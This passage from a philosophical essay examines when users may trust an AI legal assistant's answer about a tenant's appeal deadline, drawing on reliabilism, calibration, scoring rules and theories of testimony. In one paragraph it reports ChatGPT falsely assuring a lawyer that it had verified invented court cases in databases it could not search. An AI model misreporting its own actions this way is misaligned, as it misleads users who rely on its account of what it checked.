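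On this account, an improvement should help only where it supplies a route that the task lacked. Giving the assistant access to current statutes should make it more accurate on amended ones but do little for questions about weekend post, while a better date calculator should do the reverse. If both changes improved everything equally, that would count against Reynolds's division of the routes. Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory, based only on the information available for each task, could predict the same pattern. He therefore proposes a harder test on new combinations of routes and tasks. If the predictions are correct, the lawyer has a reason to group answers by the route that produced them, since answers that share a route should fail together.

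### Sensitivity and safety

A success rate is measured over many answers. Some philosophers instead require that a single belief track the truth, which depends on what the person would have believed if things had been different. This requirement has two main versions.

Sensitivity comes from Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge. A person's belief in p is sensitive if they would not have believed p by the same method had p been false. To test this, we look at the closest possible worlds in which p is false, however different they are from the actual one.

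The safety condition runs in the opposite direction, from belief to truth. *Safety lotteries and failures of the imagination* (2025) roughly defines a belief as safe when the person could not easily have held it falsely, and names Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard among the main proponents of the safety condition. To apply it, we look only at worlds close to the actual one in which the person still believes p by the same method, and ask whether p is true in them.

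Suppose three assistants each give the tenant the correct answer, "30 days". All three use the same confident tone whether their answers are right or wrong.

| How the assistant gets "30 days" | If the period were not 30 days | Sensitive? | Could the answer easily have been false? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the current statute in a database that is almost never out of date | It would read and report the other figure | yes | no | yes |
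| It recalls the figure from training, and the period has stood for fifty years with no proposal to change it | It would still say 30 | no | no | yes |
| It uses the old act, and a proposal to put 14 days in the new act failed by one vote | It would still say 30 | no | yes | no |

So the fact that a model would have sounded just as confident if it had been wrong does not settle whether its answer is sensitive or safe. In another post, sotto voce doubts that AI outputs track the truth because the model sounds confident whether or not it is right. The post contrasts the model with Bertha, a character invented by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose brain injury distorts her beliefs but not her statements. Bertha says she saw a deer, and she would not have said so if there had been none. The assistant that reads the current statute resembles Bertha because the number it gives depends on what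 the statute says, even though its tone is always the same.

Tone matters more for the tenant's belief. Suppose the second assistant still answers from training but adds a warning whenever a news search finds a recent change in the law, and the tenant believes only answers without warnings. The law has not changed, so she sees no warning and believes "30 days". If parliament had cut the period, the assistant would still have said 30, but the warning would have stopped her from believing it. Her belief is therefore sensitive even though the assistant's answer is not. If the assistant used the same tone in both cases, she would have believed the wrong answer.

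Both conditions have well-known difficulties. Sensitivity seems too strict, because it excludes the second assistant's answer and much of what people remember about stable facts. It also gives an odd result in the case of the driver among fake barns. Her belief that she sees a red barn is sensitive, because no fake is red, but her belief that she sees a barn is not, because she might have been looking at a fake. She would then know there is a red barn without knowing there is a barn.

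Safety can be too lenient. As Zhao notes, beliefs in necessary truths are trivially safe, even when someone reaches them by luck. Thirty days after 3 March is 2 April in every possible world, so if a model guessed that date, its belief could not have been false. Many defenders of safety reply that we should also consider other beliefs the method would produce in similar cases, such as a wrong date for a ruling that arrived on 4 March. They then have to decide which other beliefs are relevant, which is much the same problem as choosing a reference class.

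In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that people cannot gain knowledge by trusting generative AI, even if it is right with high probability, because trustworthiness requires safety and generative AI is an unsafe source of information. He compares it to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord. The parachute is statistically reliable, but he holds that a parachutist should not trust it because it could easily fail to open.

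The example is persuasive partly because a 1% chance of death is too high for most people, whatever causes it. To isolate safety, we would have to compare two kinds of parachute that both fail 1% of the time, one because it nearly fails on every jump and the other because one in a hundred leaves the factory torn. A jumper who knew only this would face the same risk with either, but she would still have a reason to avoid the first, because a little damp or a slightly weaker pull could make it fail far more often. Similarly, if an AI system's success rate is fragile, it is a poor guide to how often the system will be right once the questions or the surroundings change.

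The case of the three assistants also suggests that safety varies from answer to answer. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen makes a narrower claim than Pritchard's, that many true beliefs based on AI fall short of knowledge because they are unsafe. Pedersen's evidence comes largely from image classifiers, whose output can change when pixels are altered in ways no human would notice. This shows that a correct output can be very close to an error, but the tenant would need to know whether an equally small change to her question would have produced the wrong deadline.

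The lawyer can partly test this by asking the assistant the same question twenty times in different words, with irrelevant details changed, and seeing how often the answer differs. If three of the answers are "60 days", the tenant who got "30 days" was close to getting a false answer. If every answer is "30 days", she has ruled out one kind of fragility. But she has varied only the question, and the third assistant would pass this test because the danger in its case comes from the law.

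### Computational reliabilism

The lawyer now has several kinds of evidence about the assistant: a record of past answers, tests with reworded questions, and some understanding of its sources. Computational reliabilism is a form of process reliabilism that tells people how to use such evidence when they cannot follow a computation step by step. Durán and Formanek set it out in 2018 for computer simulations, which scientists often cannot follow in this way. They name four sources of reliability, each of which has a counterpart in the tenants' service:

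- **Verification and validation.** Programmers confirm that the date calculator does what its specification requires, and the lawyer compares its results with deadlines that the tribunal has enforced.
- **Robustness analysis.** The lawyer changes details that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** The service keeps the record of 1,000 answers, including the 40 errors.
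- **Expert knowledge.** Housing lawyers choose the sources, set the tests and judge whether the answers make sense.

In a later chapter, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and deep neural networks. An algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and reliability indicators determine whether it is. These include formal methods, measurements of the algorithm's performance, the competence of experts and the research cultures they work in. These indicators can support an answer even if nobody understands what happens inside the network.

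A critic could object to the word "determine". If the indicators make an algorithm reliable by definition, the outputs of a system that passed every test and satisfied every expert would count as justified even if they were usually wrong. If the indicators are only evidence of reliability, the system's actual success rate justifies its outputs, and the theory adds a way to estimate that rate. The second reading is closer to Goldman and fits the tenant's situation better. Lawyers who shared a mistake about the law could approve bad answers, and their approval would not make the assistant reliable.

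On that reading, the indicators also meet a need that reliabilism does not. Under reliabilism, a belief from a reliable process is justified whether or not anyone has investigated the process, but people who act on the belief have further duties. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that those with a stake in a computational system cannot responsibly assume its results are correct, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences. They have to assess whether the system is trustworthy, and the four sources give them somewhere to start.

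Paul Humphreys raises a different objection. Some errors are too rare to affect the success rate much, but so absurd that they should make us withdraw our confidence in the algorithm. Suppose the assistant gives 999 correct deadlines and then tells a tenant that she has 30 years to appeal. A lawyer who made this mistake would worry her colleagues far more than one who miscounted a weekend, because it would suggest she was not working out deadlines in the way they had assumed. The past success rate would then be a poor guide to cases where that difference in method matters. Durán replies by using computational reliabilism to formulate conditions meant to prevent such errors and so preserve the algorithm's reliability.

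The stakes calculation can include a rare error if someone knows its cost and frequency. An error that occurs once in 1,000 answers and costs 5,000 adds 5 to the average cost of relying on an answer, which is five times the cost of a check. But the lawyer may never have seen such an error. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 37% chance of containing none. This is a reason to test the assistant on strange questions as well as counting the errors in its ordinary answers.

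It is also hard to build a track record for a system that keeps changing. People have had a very long time to learn when eyesight fails, as sotto voce observes, whereas AI models have short records and developers soon replace them. The service can reduce this problem by running the same test questions after every update. It must revise the correct answers when the law changes, and add new questions in case the developers have trained the model on the old ones.

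Reliability can also come from the people and procedures around a model. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) describes false output from generative AI as inevitable but holds that the technology can still contribute reliably to scientific knowledge within suitable workflows. In the invented figures, if the lawyer checks and corrects every answer on a recently amended statute, tenants receive 990 correct answers out of 1,000, so the workflow is 99% accurate. The assistant alone is still 96% accurate, which is below the threshold for relying on it unchecked. A tenant who receives her answer through this workflow should use the workflow's accuracy to judge how likely the answer is to be correct.

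### Calibration

The tenant can sometimes avoid sorting answers by statute if the assistant states how confident it is in each one. The tenant can use these figures if they are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level.

Suppose three assistants answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets the same 960 right. The first states 99% confidence in its answers about settled statutes and 70% in those about amended ones. The second always states 96%, and the third always states 99%. The tenants rely on an answer when the stated confidence is above 98% and otherwise pay for a check.

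| Stated confidence | Average calibration error | Brier score | Total cost to tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or 70%, depending on the statute | 0.1 percentage points | 0.031 | 600 |
| Always 96% | 0 | 0.038 | 1,000 |
| Always 99% | 3 percentage points | 0.039 | 2,000 |

The calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over all the answers. The assistant that always states 96% has a calibration error of zero, but its figures don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score also rewards an assistant for separating true answers from false ones. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. In this example, it ranks the assistants in the same order as their cost to the tenants.

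Models can be badly calibrated, and one model's calibration can vary greatly between subjects. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, GPT-3.5, now an old model, overstated its accuracy by 66 percentage points on mathematical word problems and by 18 on science questions. A claim about calibration therefore also needs a reference class, the set of questions it covers. An assistant could be calibrated over all its legal answers because its excessive caution about contracts offsets its overconfidence about deadlines.

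Most answers come without a number, so readers may look for signs of confidence in the wording. Magnus explains that this often works with human writers because people who learn to write like physicists usually learn some physics along the way. The connection doesn't hold for chatbots, which can produce an expert's style whether or not the content is right. He cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting invented court opinions. ChatGPT had assured one of them that it had confirmed the cases in legal databases, which it could not search. Many assistants can now search such databases, but the log of a search is better evidence than the assistant's assurance that it checked.

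Hedging is no more dependable than confidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counts "performed" markers of uncertainty, which express hesitancy without reflecting real grounds for it. Their density averaged 0.114 in text from language models, 0.057 in text by human experts and 0.058 in text by non-experts. This complicates the common complaint that models always sound sure. A model that adds "it is generally advisable to confirm" to every deadline helps the tenant no more than one that never hedges, because neither practice distinguishes true answers from false ones.

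### How scoring can reward guessing

An assistant that is unsure can also decline to answer. Whether it does depends partly on how developers score it. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns none. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever p is above 0, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

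Suppose one assistant answers all 100 questions about recently amended statutes and gets 70 right. Another answers only 50, gets 49 right, and tells the other 50 tenants to look the deadline up. The first scores 70 on the test and the second scores 49. But if each error counts as 50 units of harm to a tenant and each referral as 1, the first assistant does 1,500 units of harm and the second does 100. Developers who chose by test score would pick the assistant that does fifteen times as much harm.

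A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. If a wrong answer loses k points, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is above 0 only if

p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 1, a model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. With k = 49, it should answer only if p is above 98%, the same threshold the tenant uses to decide whether to check. Under this second scoring, the first assistant gets −1,400 points and the second gets 0, so the difference in their scores equals the difference in their costs.

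The penalty has to suit the use. For someone settling a bet about an old film, a wrong answer does little harm, and a test with k = 49 would favour an assistant that refuses too often. A developer whose model serves both kinds of user could report accuracy, errors and refusals separately, so that the tenants' service can apply its own penalty. A model can follow a threshold well only if it estimates p accurately. If it puts p at 99% for every deadline, it will answer all 100 questions under either scoring rule, and 30 tenants will still get the wrong date.

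## Deciding what entitles the user to believe the system

A system can be reliable even though a particular user is not entitled to believe it. Suppose the tenant's cousin has mistakenly told her that the advice service's assistant is a parody that makes up its answers. She asks about her deadline anyway, gets "30 days", and believes it because she was hoping for a long period. The lawyer's record of 1,000 answers is still just as good, but the tenant ignored a reason to doubt this one. Conversely, if an update ruined the assistant's accuracy this morning and nobody has noticed, a tenant who has used it successfully for a year may still be entitled to believe it.

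Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of right in connection with testimony, their term for telling people things, in court or elsewhere. They disagree about what a hearer needs before she may believe what someone tells her.

### Four theories of testimony

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent evidence that what she hears is credible. In Goldberg's (2010) version, in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, she must have positive reasons for accepting the testimony, nothing may defeat those reasons, and they must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The last condition is hard for the tenant to meet. The lawyer's figure of 96% is a positive reason, but the tenant's only source for it is the service. She also needs evidence she has gathered herself, such as finding that the assistant's answers about three earlier letters matched the dates printed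 on them. A common objection is that people rarely have such evidence. Most of us, for example, learned our own date of birth from parents whose reliability we had never checked.

Anti-reductionists treat testimony as a basic source of justification and hold that beliefs based on it are presumptively justified (Almotahari 2025, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*). On this view, the tenant doesn't need to know the assistant's track record, as long as she has no defeaters, or reasons to doubt its answer. Her neighbour's story about a wrong deadline could be one. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes is a weaker reason for doubt, since caseworkers make mistakes too. A notice that it often gets deadlines wrong would remove the presumption. But the presumption helps the tenant only if the assistant's answer counts as testimony.

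The assurance view, which Angus Ross and Richard Moran developed, holds that a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker because the speaker takes responsibility for the claim. On the reconstruction in *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, a belief's testimonial justification consists in some speaker being responsible for its truth by having asserted it, provided that background conditions hold, such as the speaker's knowledge and sincerity. If a caseworker tells the tenant "30 days", the tenant may refer anyone who challenges her to the caseworker, and may complain if the answer is wrong. On the assurance view, her right to hold the caseworker to the answer is itself her justification, whereas other theorists could treat the caseworker's willingness to answer for it as evidence that it is true. If the answer came from the assistant, the assurance view still requires someone to be answerable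 for it.

Eavesdroppers are a problem for this view. A man in the waiting room who overhears the caseworker seems as justified as the tenant, though nobody gave him an assurance. Defenders can reply that speakers owe something to eavesdroppers too, or that overhearing is a different way of forming a belief.

Retraction is a harder case. A speaker can take back an assertion without calling it false or giving a reason, and she is then no longer responsible for its truth. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* argues that the hearer's belief can still be justified. Suppose the caseworker calls back to withdraw what she said about the deadline, and the tenant knows that a new office rule requires this after every call. The caseworker knows as much about the law as she did when she gave the answer, so the tenant seems to have as much right to believe "30 days" as before, even though nobody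 is now responsible for its truth.

On Jennifer Lackey's statement view, from *Learning from Words* (2008), the reliability of a speaker's statements matters, rather than the speaker's beliefs. In Lackey's best-known case, a creationist teacher named Stella teaches her pupils evolutionary theory because she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. Stella doesn't believe the theory, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. Lackey also requires the hearer to have no undefeated defeaters (unanswered reasons to doubt the claim) and to have some positive reasons for believing it, though these needn't justify the belief by themselves.

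On Lackey's view, the assistant's statements about deadlines must be reliable, whether or not the assistant believes them. The tenant must also have some reason to accept them, such as having found the assistant through a tenants' organisation she has dealt with before. This view applies to AI more easily than the assurance view because it does not require a speaker who gives her word. But someone must still decide which of the assistant's statements to count when measuring its reliability, so the view has the same reference class problem as process reliabilism.

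### Whether a language model can assert anything

Many philosophers hold that speakers testify only when they assert something. The definition of assertion used so far left open whether a machine can make a commitment of its own. The debate about AI testimony concerns stricter definitions.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement follows from their view of assertion as a social practice governed by norms. A language model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. If developers train the model further so that its answers are correct or match its sources, its outputs may have a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that the model still fails the second requirement.

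A caseworker who gives wrong deadlines can lose her reputation or her job, so she has a reason to take care. A tenant can give the assistant's answer a bad rating, and developers may use such ratings to train the next version. Whether a bad rating counts as a sanction depends on whether a sanction must matter to the one who receives it or need only change what it does next.

Almotahari reaches a similar conclusion from Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which rational speakers cooperate to serve the accepted purpose of the exchange. The argument runs:

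1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the hearer, meaning a disposition to give the hearer's conversational goal its proper weight and speak accordingly.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way people do when assertion goes well, by giving their word.
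5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

Almotahari supports step 2 by considering how people may treat a chatbot. Anyone who is shown respect within a joint project owes respect in return. Someone who walks away from a caseworker in the middle of her sentence owes her an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a model is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the model had no discursive respect for the user, because otherwise the user would have had to return it.

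However, the reason we owe models no discursive respect may be that rudeness can't harm them, as Almotahari suggests. A model that nobody can harm might still be disposed to work out what the tenant needs and answer accurately. Almotahari would deny that this disposition is discursive respect, since real respect creates an obligation to return it. But the tenant's right to believe "30 days" seems to depend more on the assistant's disposition to get deadlines right than on whether rudeness could harm it.

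Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, raise a related question. They ask why, if an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion, the same announcement from a computer isn't one, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari replies that people can learn from a machine that asserts nothing, as they do from a reliable clock. On this account, the assistant may be an indicator from which the tenant can read a deadline, rather than an informant who tells her.

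Even if the assistant can't make assertions of its own, it may make them for someone else. Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. A spokesperson's statement can commit a company, and in the same way "30 days" might count as the advice service's assertion, even if nobody there has read it. This would give the assurance view the responsible party it needs. But the service may also display a notice telling tenants not to rely on the assistant. It would then be withdrawing its word before giving it, and on the assurance view the tenant would have no testimonial justification, however accurate the assistant was. (Whether the law would hold the service to the answer is a separate question.)

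Goldberg argues that testimony doesn't require assertion. In his example, a speaker has such high standards that even her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A hearer who knows her record believes something because she speculated it. He relies on her to have got it right, so Goldberg counts the speculation as testimony, even though she never claimed any authority. Goldberg adds that the further a speech act falls short of assertion, the more the hearer must do to gain knowledge from it. If the assistant's answers are at best like speculations, the tenant can still learn from them, but she needs to know the assistant's record.

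### Instruments, technologies and models

Some philosophers think AI output is even less like testimony. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a language model's words have no meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions, but allows that people can still gain knowledge from them. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and connects the study of chatbots with the epistemology of scientific instruments.

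If the assistant is an instrument, the tenant should treat "30 days" much like a thermometer reading. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, quotes Goldberg's definition of an instrument-based belief as one formed by relying on an instrument's output. Freiman also discusses Ernest Sosa, who holds that people may trust their senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they build up by using it and finding it accurate. An anti-reductionist about human testimony could therefore still require the tenant to have evidence about the assistant.

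Freiman thinks that neither category fits. Theories of instruments suit gauges and indicator lights. They explain how someone comes to trust the green light on a phone charger, but they concentrate on the light and her eyesight and say little about the proposition that the battery is full. Theories of testimony do deal with propositions, but they usually assume that the testifier has intentions, bears responsibility for what she says and can be an object of trust. Freiman therefore proposes a third category:

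| Kind of belief | Source | What the source provides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony-based | human | a statement in words | A caseworker tells the tenant she has 30 days |
| Instrument-based | not human | a sign or reading | A driver sees that the fuel gauge is at half |
| Technology-based | not human | a statement in words | The assistant answers "30 days" |

Freiman (2024) later proposed the concept of "AI-testimony" for outputs that express propositions, are generated and delivered by a system with no other human directly involved, and seem to the recipient like a human's. Others think a new category is unnecessary. Green, whose view Freiman rejects, argues that beliefs from machines and from people have the same content and epistemic status, and that the hearer forms them through the same ability and experiences them the same way. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony"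 possible?*, also defends AI testimony and finds Freiman's intermediate concept superfluous. Another proposal classifies a belief by whether the recipient treats the system as an instrument or as a testifier, so two tenants could form different kinds of belief from the same answer.

The tenant can't determine from any of these labels how much evidence she needs. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) makes a similar complaint about attempts to revise the concept of testimony or invent new concepts for AI. Bell recommends treating AI systems as human testifiers only within a model, as scientists use analogies. The user can then ask which human experts she would trust in a comparable position, and she doesn't have to believe that the system has intentions. Bell's account draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished the ways a model and its subject are known to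 be alike, the ways they are known to differ, and the ways still open to investigation.

Like a caseworker, the assistant answers the tenant's questions and has a track record, but it has no career to lose. Its mistakes also may not follow the same pattern as a person's. A caseworker who can explain a difficult appeal rule can probably count to 30, but the tenant shouldn't assume the same of the assistant.

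### Why familiar ways of judging a source fail

Magnus examines five ways readers judge claims online and argues that each works badly for chatbots. One is to judge a claim by its style, which is a poor guide because models can imitate experts without having their knowledge.

Another approach is to ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one because it has a model of what people say, but no independent model of the world. Suppose a language model were trained on chess games and everything people have written about chess. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Magnus considers a counterexample, a model trained only on records of the board game Othello, which seems to represent the board internally. He replies that a chatbot's model of a game would be only one part of its model of all discourse,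 so debates about the game's history or Shakespeare's play could influence its moves.

This argument is weaker against an assistant that looks up the statute. Magnus himself observes that accurate citation requires consulting sources, which a computer can do by querying a database. If the assistant does this and reports the result correctly, its answer depends on more than patterns of discourse. The tenant would still need a reason to think the assistant had done this.

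Readers can also judge whether the content is plausible, which still helps them reject absurd answers. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone shows to be wrong. But plausibility is little reason to believe a chatbot's answer, because the chatbot doesn't distinguish conjectures from assertions as a person would. The tenant could use this method to reject "30 years", but not to choose between 30 days and 14.

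A reader can also test a source on topics they already know and, if it does well, trust it on others. Magnus calls this calibration, a different use of the word from the match between stated confidence and accuracy. The method works for people because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT correctly explained inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then gave a badly wrong answer about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. The thesis is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers. When asked about it in a new conversation, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. The earlier, correct exchange had prompted it to invent an answer.

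These examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and a newer system might handle them well. The method can still mislead people if they test a system on easy questions and rely on it for obscure ones. The lawyer avoids this by testing the assistant on the kind of question tenants ask, in both new and long conversations.

Finally, readers can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, and that a reader who then consults traditional sources did not need the chatbot. In the second claim, Magnus overlooks how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. The tenant may not know which of a hundred statutes sets her deadline, but if the assistant names the section, she can read it in a minute. The UCI Libraries guide *How do I know if I can trust the information* recommends asking an AI tool for sources and trying to verify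 them, since the text has no author to investigate. A tenant who verifies the source before acting is no longer relying on the assistant.

Magnus acknowledges that his survey doesn't rule out ever trusting a chatbot, but he concludes that people should do so only if they have a reason they can explain clearly. In practice, this is close to reductionism about chatbots. A record of correct answers to similar questions would give the tenant such a reason, but she usually has to get that record from another person.

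### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that when people seem to rely on a machine's word, they are really relying on a person who has vouched for it. They draw on Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim means committing to defend it with reasons and to act consistently with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab her favourite toy and run hasn't grasped what she is saying. They conclude that machines can't testify, because speakers are responsible for what they assert and machines can't be responsible for what they do.

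Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, because the squawk and the colour reliably go together, but she can't treat the parrot as having made a claim that it must defend. They argue that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for the machine. A person who vouches for it remains responsible for the claim. Answering a challenge with "the machine said so" may excuse that person, but it gives no reason to believe the claim.

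They don't require the person who vouches to understand the machine's inner workings. It may be enough that someone whose peers respect her judgement has observed over time that the machine is reliable. The lawyer who checked 1,000 answers seems to qualify. But she can vouch only for the assistant's record, since she has never seen this tenant's question. The tenant can take the lawyer's word that such answers are usually right, and infer that "30 days" is probably right too.

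The claim that outputs are worthless unless someone vouches for them seems too strong, given what Sparrow and Flenady allow about the parrot. They accept that a person can watch a machine's outputs, conclude that the outputs track something, and take responsibility for forming beliefs from them. A tenant who has checked the assistant against her own letters for a year can therefore use its answers as evidence without anyone else's assurance. Their argument is stronger for a new user, who has no such experience and must depend on what others tell her about the system.

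What the machine can do also matters. Sparrow and Flenady point out that ChatGPT can report that a red thing isn't green but can't stop at a red light. An AI system that drives a car can stop, and an agent that files appeals can act on the deadline it has calculated. Such systems meet part of Brandom's requirement, since their actions can fit their statements, but they would still fail the part about responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady attribute that failure to machines' lack of the expressive faces and bodies that would let us recognise remorse or suffering in them. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument depends only on the widely held conclusion that machines aren't moral agents.

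The testimony gap also creates a risk of injustice. The service might name a caseworker as responsible for every answer the assistant gives, though she can't check the answers and never agreed to accept that responsibility. Tenants could then blame her for a wrong deadline, but naming her wouldn't give them any more reason to believe what the assistant tells them.

### Whether a system without knowledge can pass it on

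According to another argument, the assistant can't give the tenant knowledge it doesn't have. Baggio examines the principles behind this argument in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*. The principle for testimony is that if a hearer knows something, and believes it solely because a speaker testified to it, then the speaker knows it too. If the assistant has no beliefs, it presumably has no knowledge. A tenant who believes "30 days" solely because the assistant said so would then not know her deadline, however reliable the assistant was.

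Under a parallel principle for inference, anyone who knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must also know the premise. This principle has plausible counterexamples. A man looks at his accurate watch, reads 2:58, and concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at 7. It is actually 2:57, so his premise is false and he doesn't know it, but he surely knows that he isn't late. Baggio explains that if the man learned of the error, he could instead use the premise "it is about 2:58", which is true and supports the same conclusion. Gettier's Smith, who reasons from the false premise that Jones owns a Ford, has no similar replacement, so his true conclusion isn't knowledge.

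Baggio challenges the principle for testimony by comparing Lackey's creationist teacher with an imagined AI system, HealthBot-X. A patient has had pain and muscle weakness for five years, and his doctors can't find the cause. From his scans and history, the system suggests a rare neurological disorder. The doctors believe the diagnosis because of the system's output, and a blood test confirms it. The teacher rejects what she teaches and the system believes nothing, but both act as competent intermediaries, and Baggio argues that both can give others knowledge they themselves lack.

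The medical case is less clear than the classroom one because the doctors may have come to know the diagnosis only from the blood test, not from the system's output. Baggio considers a similar objection, that the teacher and the AI system are mere conduits for knowledge that comes from textbooks or test results. Following Lackey, he replies that we would credit the teacher with helping her pupils to learn if she believed the theory, so it begs the question to deny her that credit because she doesn't believe it. This reply works better for the teacher than for a diagnosis that doctors then tested.

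Baggio sets aside a weaker principle, which requires only that the first person in a chain of testimony knows the claim. Lackey's case does not count against it, since biologists know the theory that the teacher passes on. The tenant's case also satisfies it if the assistant counts as a link in the chain, because the people who published the statute know what period it sets. A better test is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which Baggio describes as an originator of new knowledge. When it predicts a structure that nobody has determined, nobody earlier in the chain knew the answer.

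But biologists who believe such a prediction usually have evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy, so their belief doesn't rest solely on its output. This suggests a general limit on the counter-closure argument. Baggio notes that reductionists think a hearer always relies on background beliefs about the speaker as well as on the speaker's word, which makes it hard to satisfy the condition that she believes "solely" on the basis of testimony. A tenant who infers from the assistant's record that its answer is probably right doesn't need the assistant to know anything.

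The principle is also about knowledge, whereas entitlement concerns the right to believe. A similar principle for entitlement would fail, because a tenant can have a right to believe an answer even when the assistant lacks good grounds for it. For example, the assistant that read the superseded statute had no good grounds for "30 days", but a tenant who knew its excellent record and had no access to its sources could reasonably believe the answer.

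### Deferring to an authority

Even if the tenant is entitled to believe the assistant, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion, such as a vague memory that the period is 14 days. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when someone is an authority for me, the fact that they believe something replaces my own reasons about the matter instead of being added to them. She adapts this view from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, in which an authority's directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. For Zagzebski, deference is justified when a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

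The main argument for replacement is that if an authority is right more often than I am, I will do worse whenever I let my own reasons override hers. The assistant is 98.9% accurate on settled statutes. If the tenant's memory for deadlines is right 70% of the time, and she follows it whenever it disagrees with the assistant, she will be right only 70% of the time.

She could also weigh the two without letting her memory win. Assume that the only possible answers are 30 and 14 days, and that her errors are independent of the assistant's. When the two disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is

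(0.989 × 0.3) / (0.989 × 0.3 + 0.011 × 0.7) ≈ 97.4%.

She should still believe "30 days". But if missing the deadline would be 50 times as bad as having to check, she should rely on the answer without checking only if she is more than 98% confident in it, so the disagreement gives her a reason to look up the statute. If she had ignored her memory, she would have stayed at 98.9% and relied on the answer. Full replacement therefore discards a little useful information, but it protects people who would give their own opinions too much weight, as the tenant might if she were sure she remembered correctly.

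Lackey objects that replacement leaves a person unable to recognise an authority's absurd mistakes. If the assistant answers "30 years", the tenant rejects it because of her own beliefs about deadlines, which she is supposed to have set aside. A defender of replacement can reply that such a strange answer is evidence that the source isn't functioning as an authority. This seems right, but the tenant must then still be able to use her beliefs about deadlines to judge the source. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions we weigh alongside other evidence.

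Zagzebski's account needs some changes to apply to AI, because her authorities are people with beliefs and her case for trusting them begins with self-trust. She argues that because I trust my own faculties and desire for truth, to be consistent I must also trust other people who have them. The tenant can't extend this reasoning to the assistant unless she has grounds for thinking that it resembles her in these respects. The track-record argument still works if we replace what the authority believes with what the system states, as Lackey does for testimony in general. The case for deferring to an AI system then rests entirely on evidence of how well it performs.

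That evidence supports deferring to the system only on particular kinds of question. In the lawyer's figures, the system's accuracy on settled statutes fell to 86.7% for rulings that came by weekend post. A tenant who knows this should stop deferring to the system when her ruling arrives on a Saturday, even if she has no opinion about the deadline.

Deference also gives her an answer without an explanation. If the tribunal issues a corrected ruling the following week, she won't know whether the 30 days start again, and will have to ask.

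## Establishing permission to act on the claim

A tenant may be entitled to believe the claim "30 days" but still need someone's permission to act on it. Computer scientists have written formal rules for accepting another agent's claims and for obeying its instructions. The two sets of rules can look alike, so it is easy to mistake permission to act on a claim for evidence that the claim is true.

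### From a message to a belief

Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, restate a logic of trust by Churn-Jung Liau. It has three operators:

- B_i F: agent i believes F.
- I_ij F: agent j has informed agent i of F.
- T_ij F: agent i trusts j's judgement on whether F is true.

The central axiom connects them:

(B_i I_ij F ∧ T_ij F) → B_i F

If the tenant believes the assistant has told her that she has 30 days, and she trusts the assistant on that claim, then she believes the claim. So if she knows what the assistant told her and still does not believe it, she does not trust the assistant on that claim.

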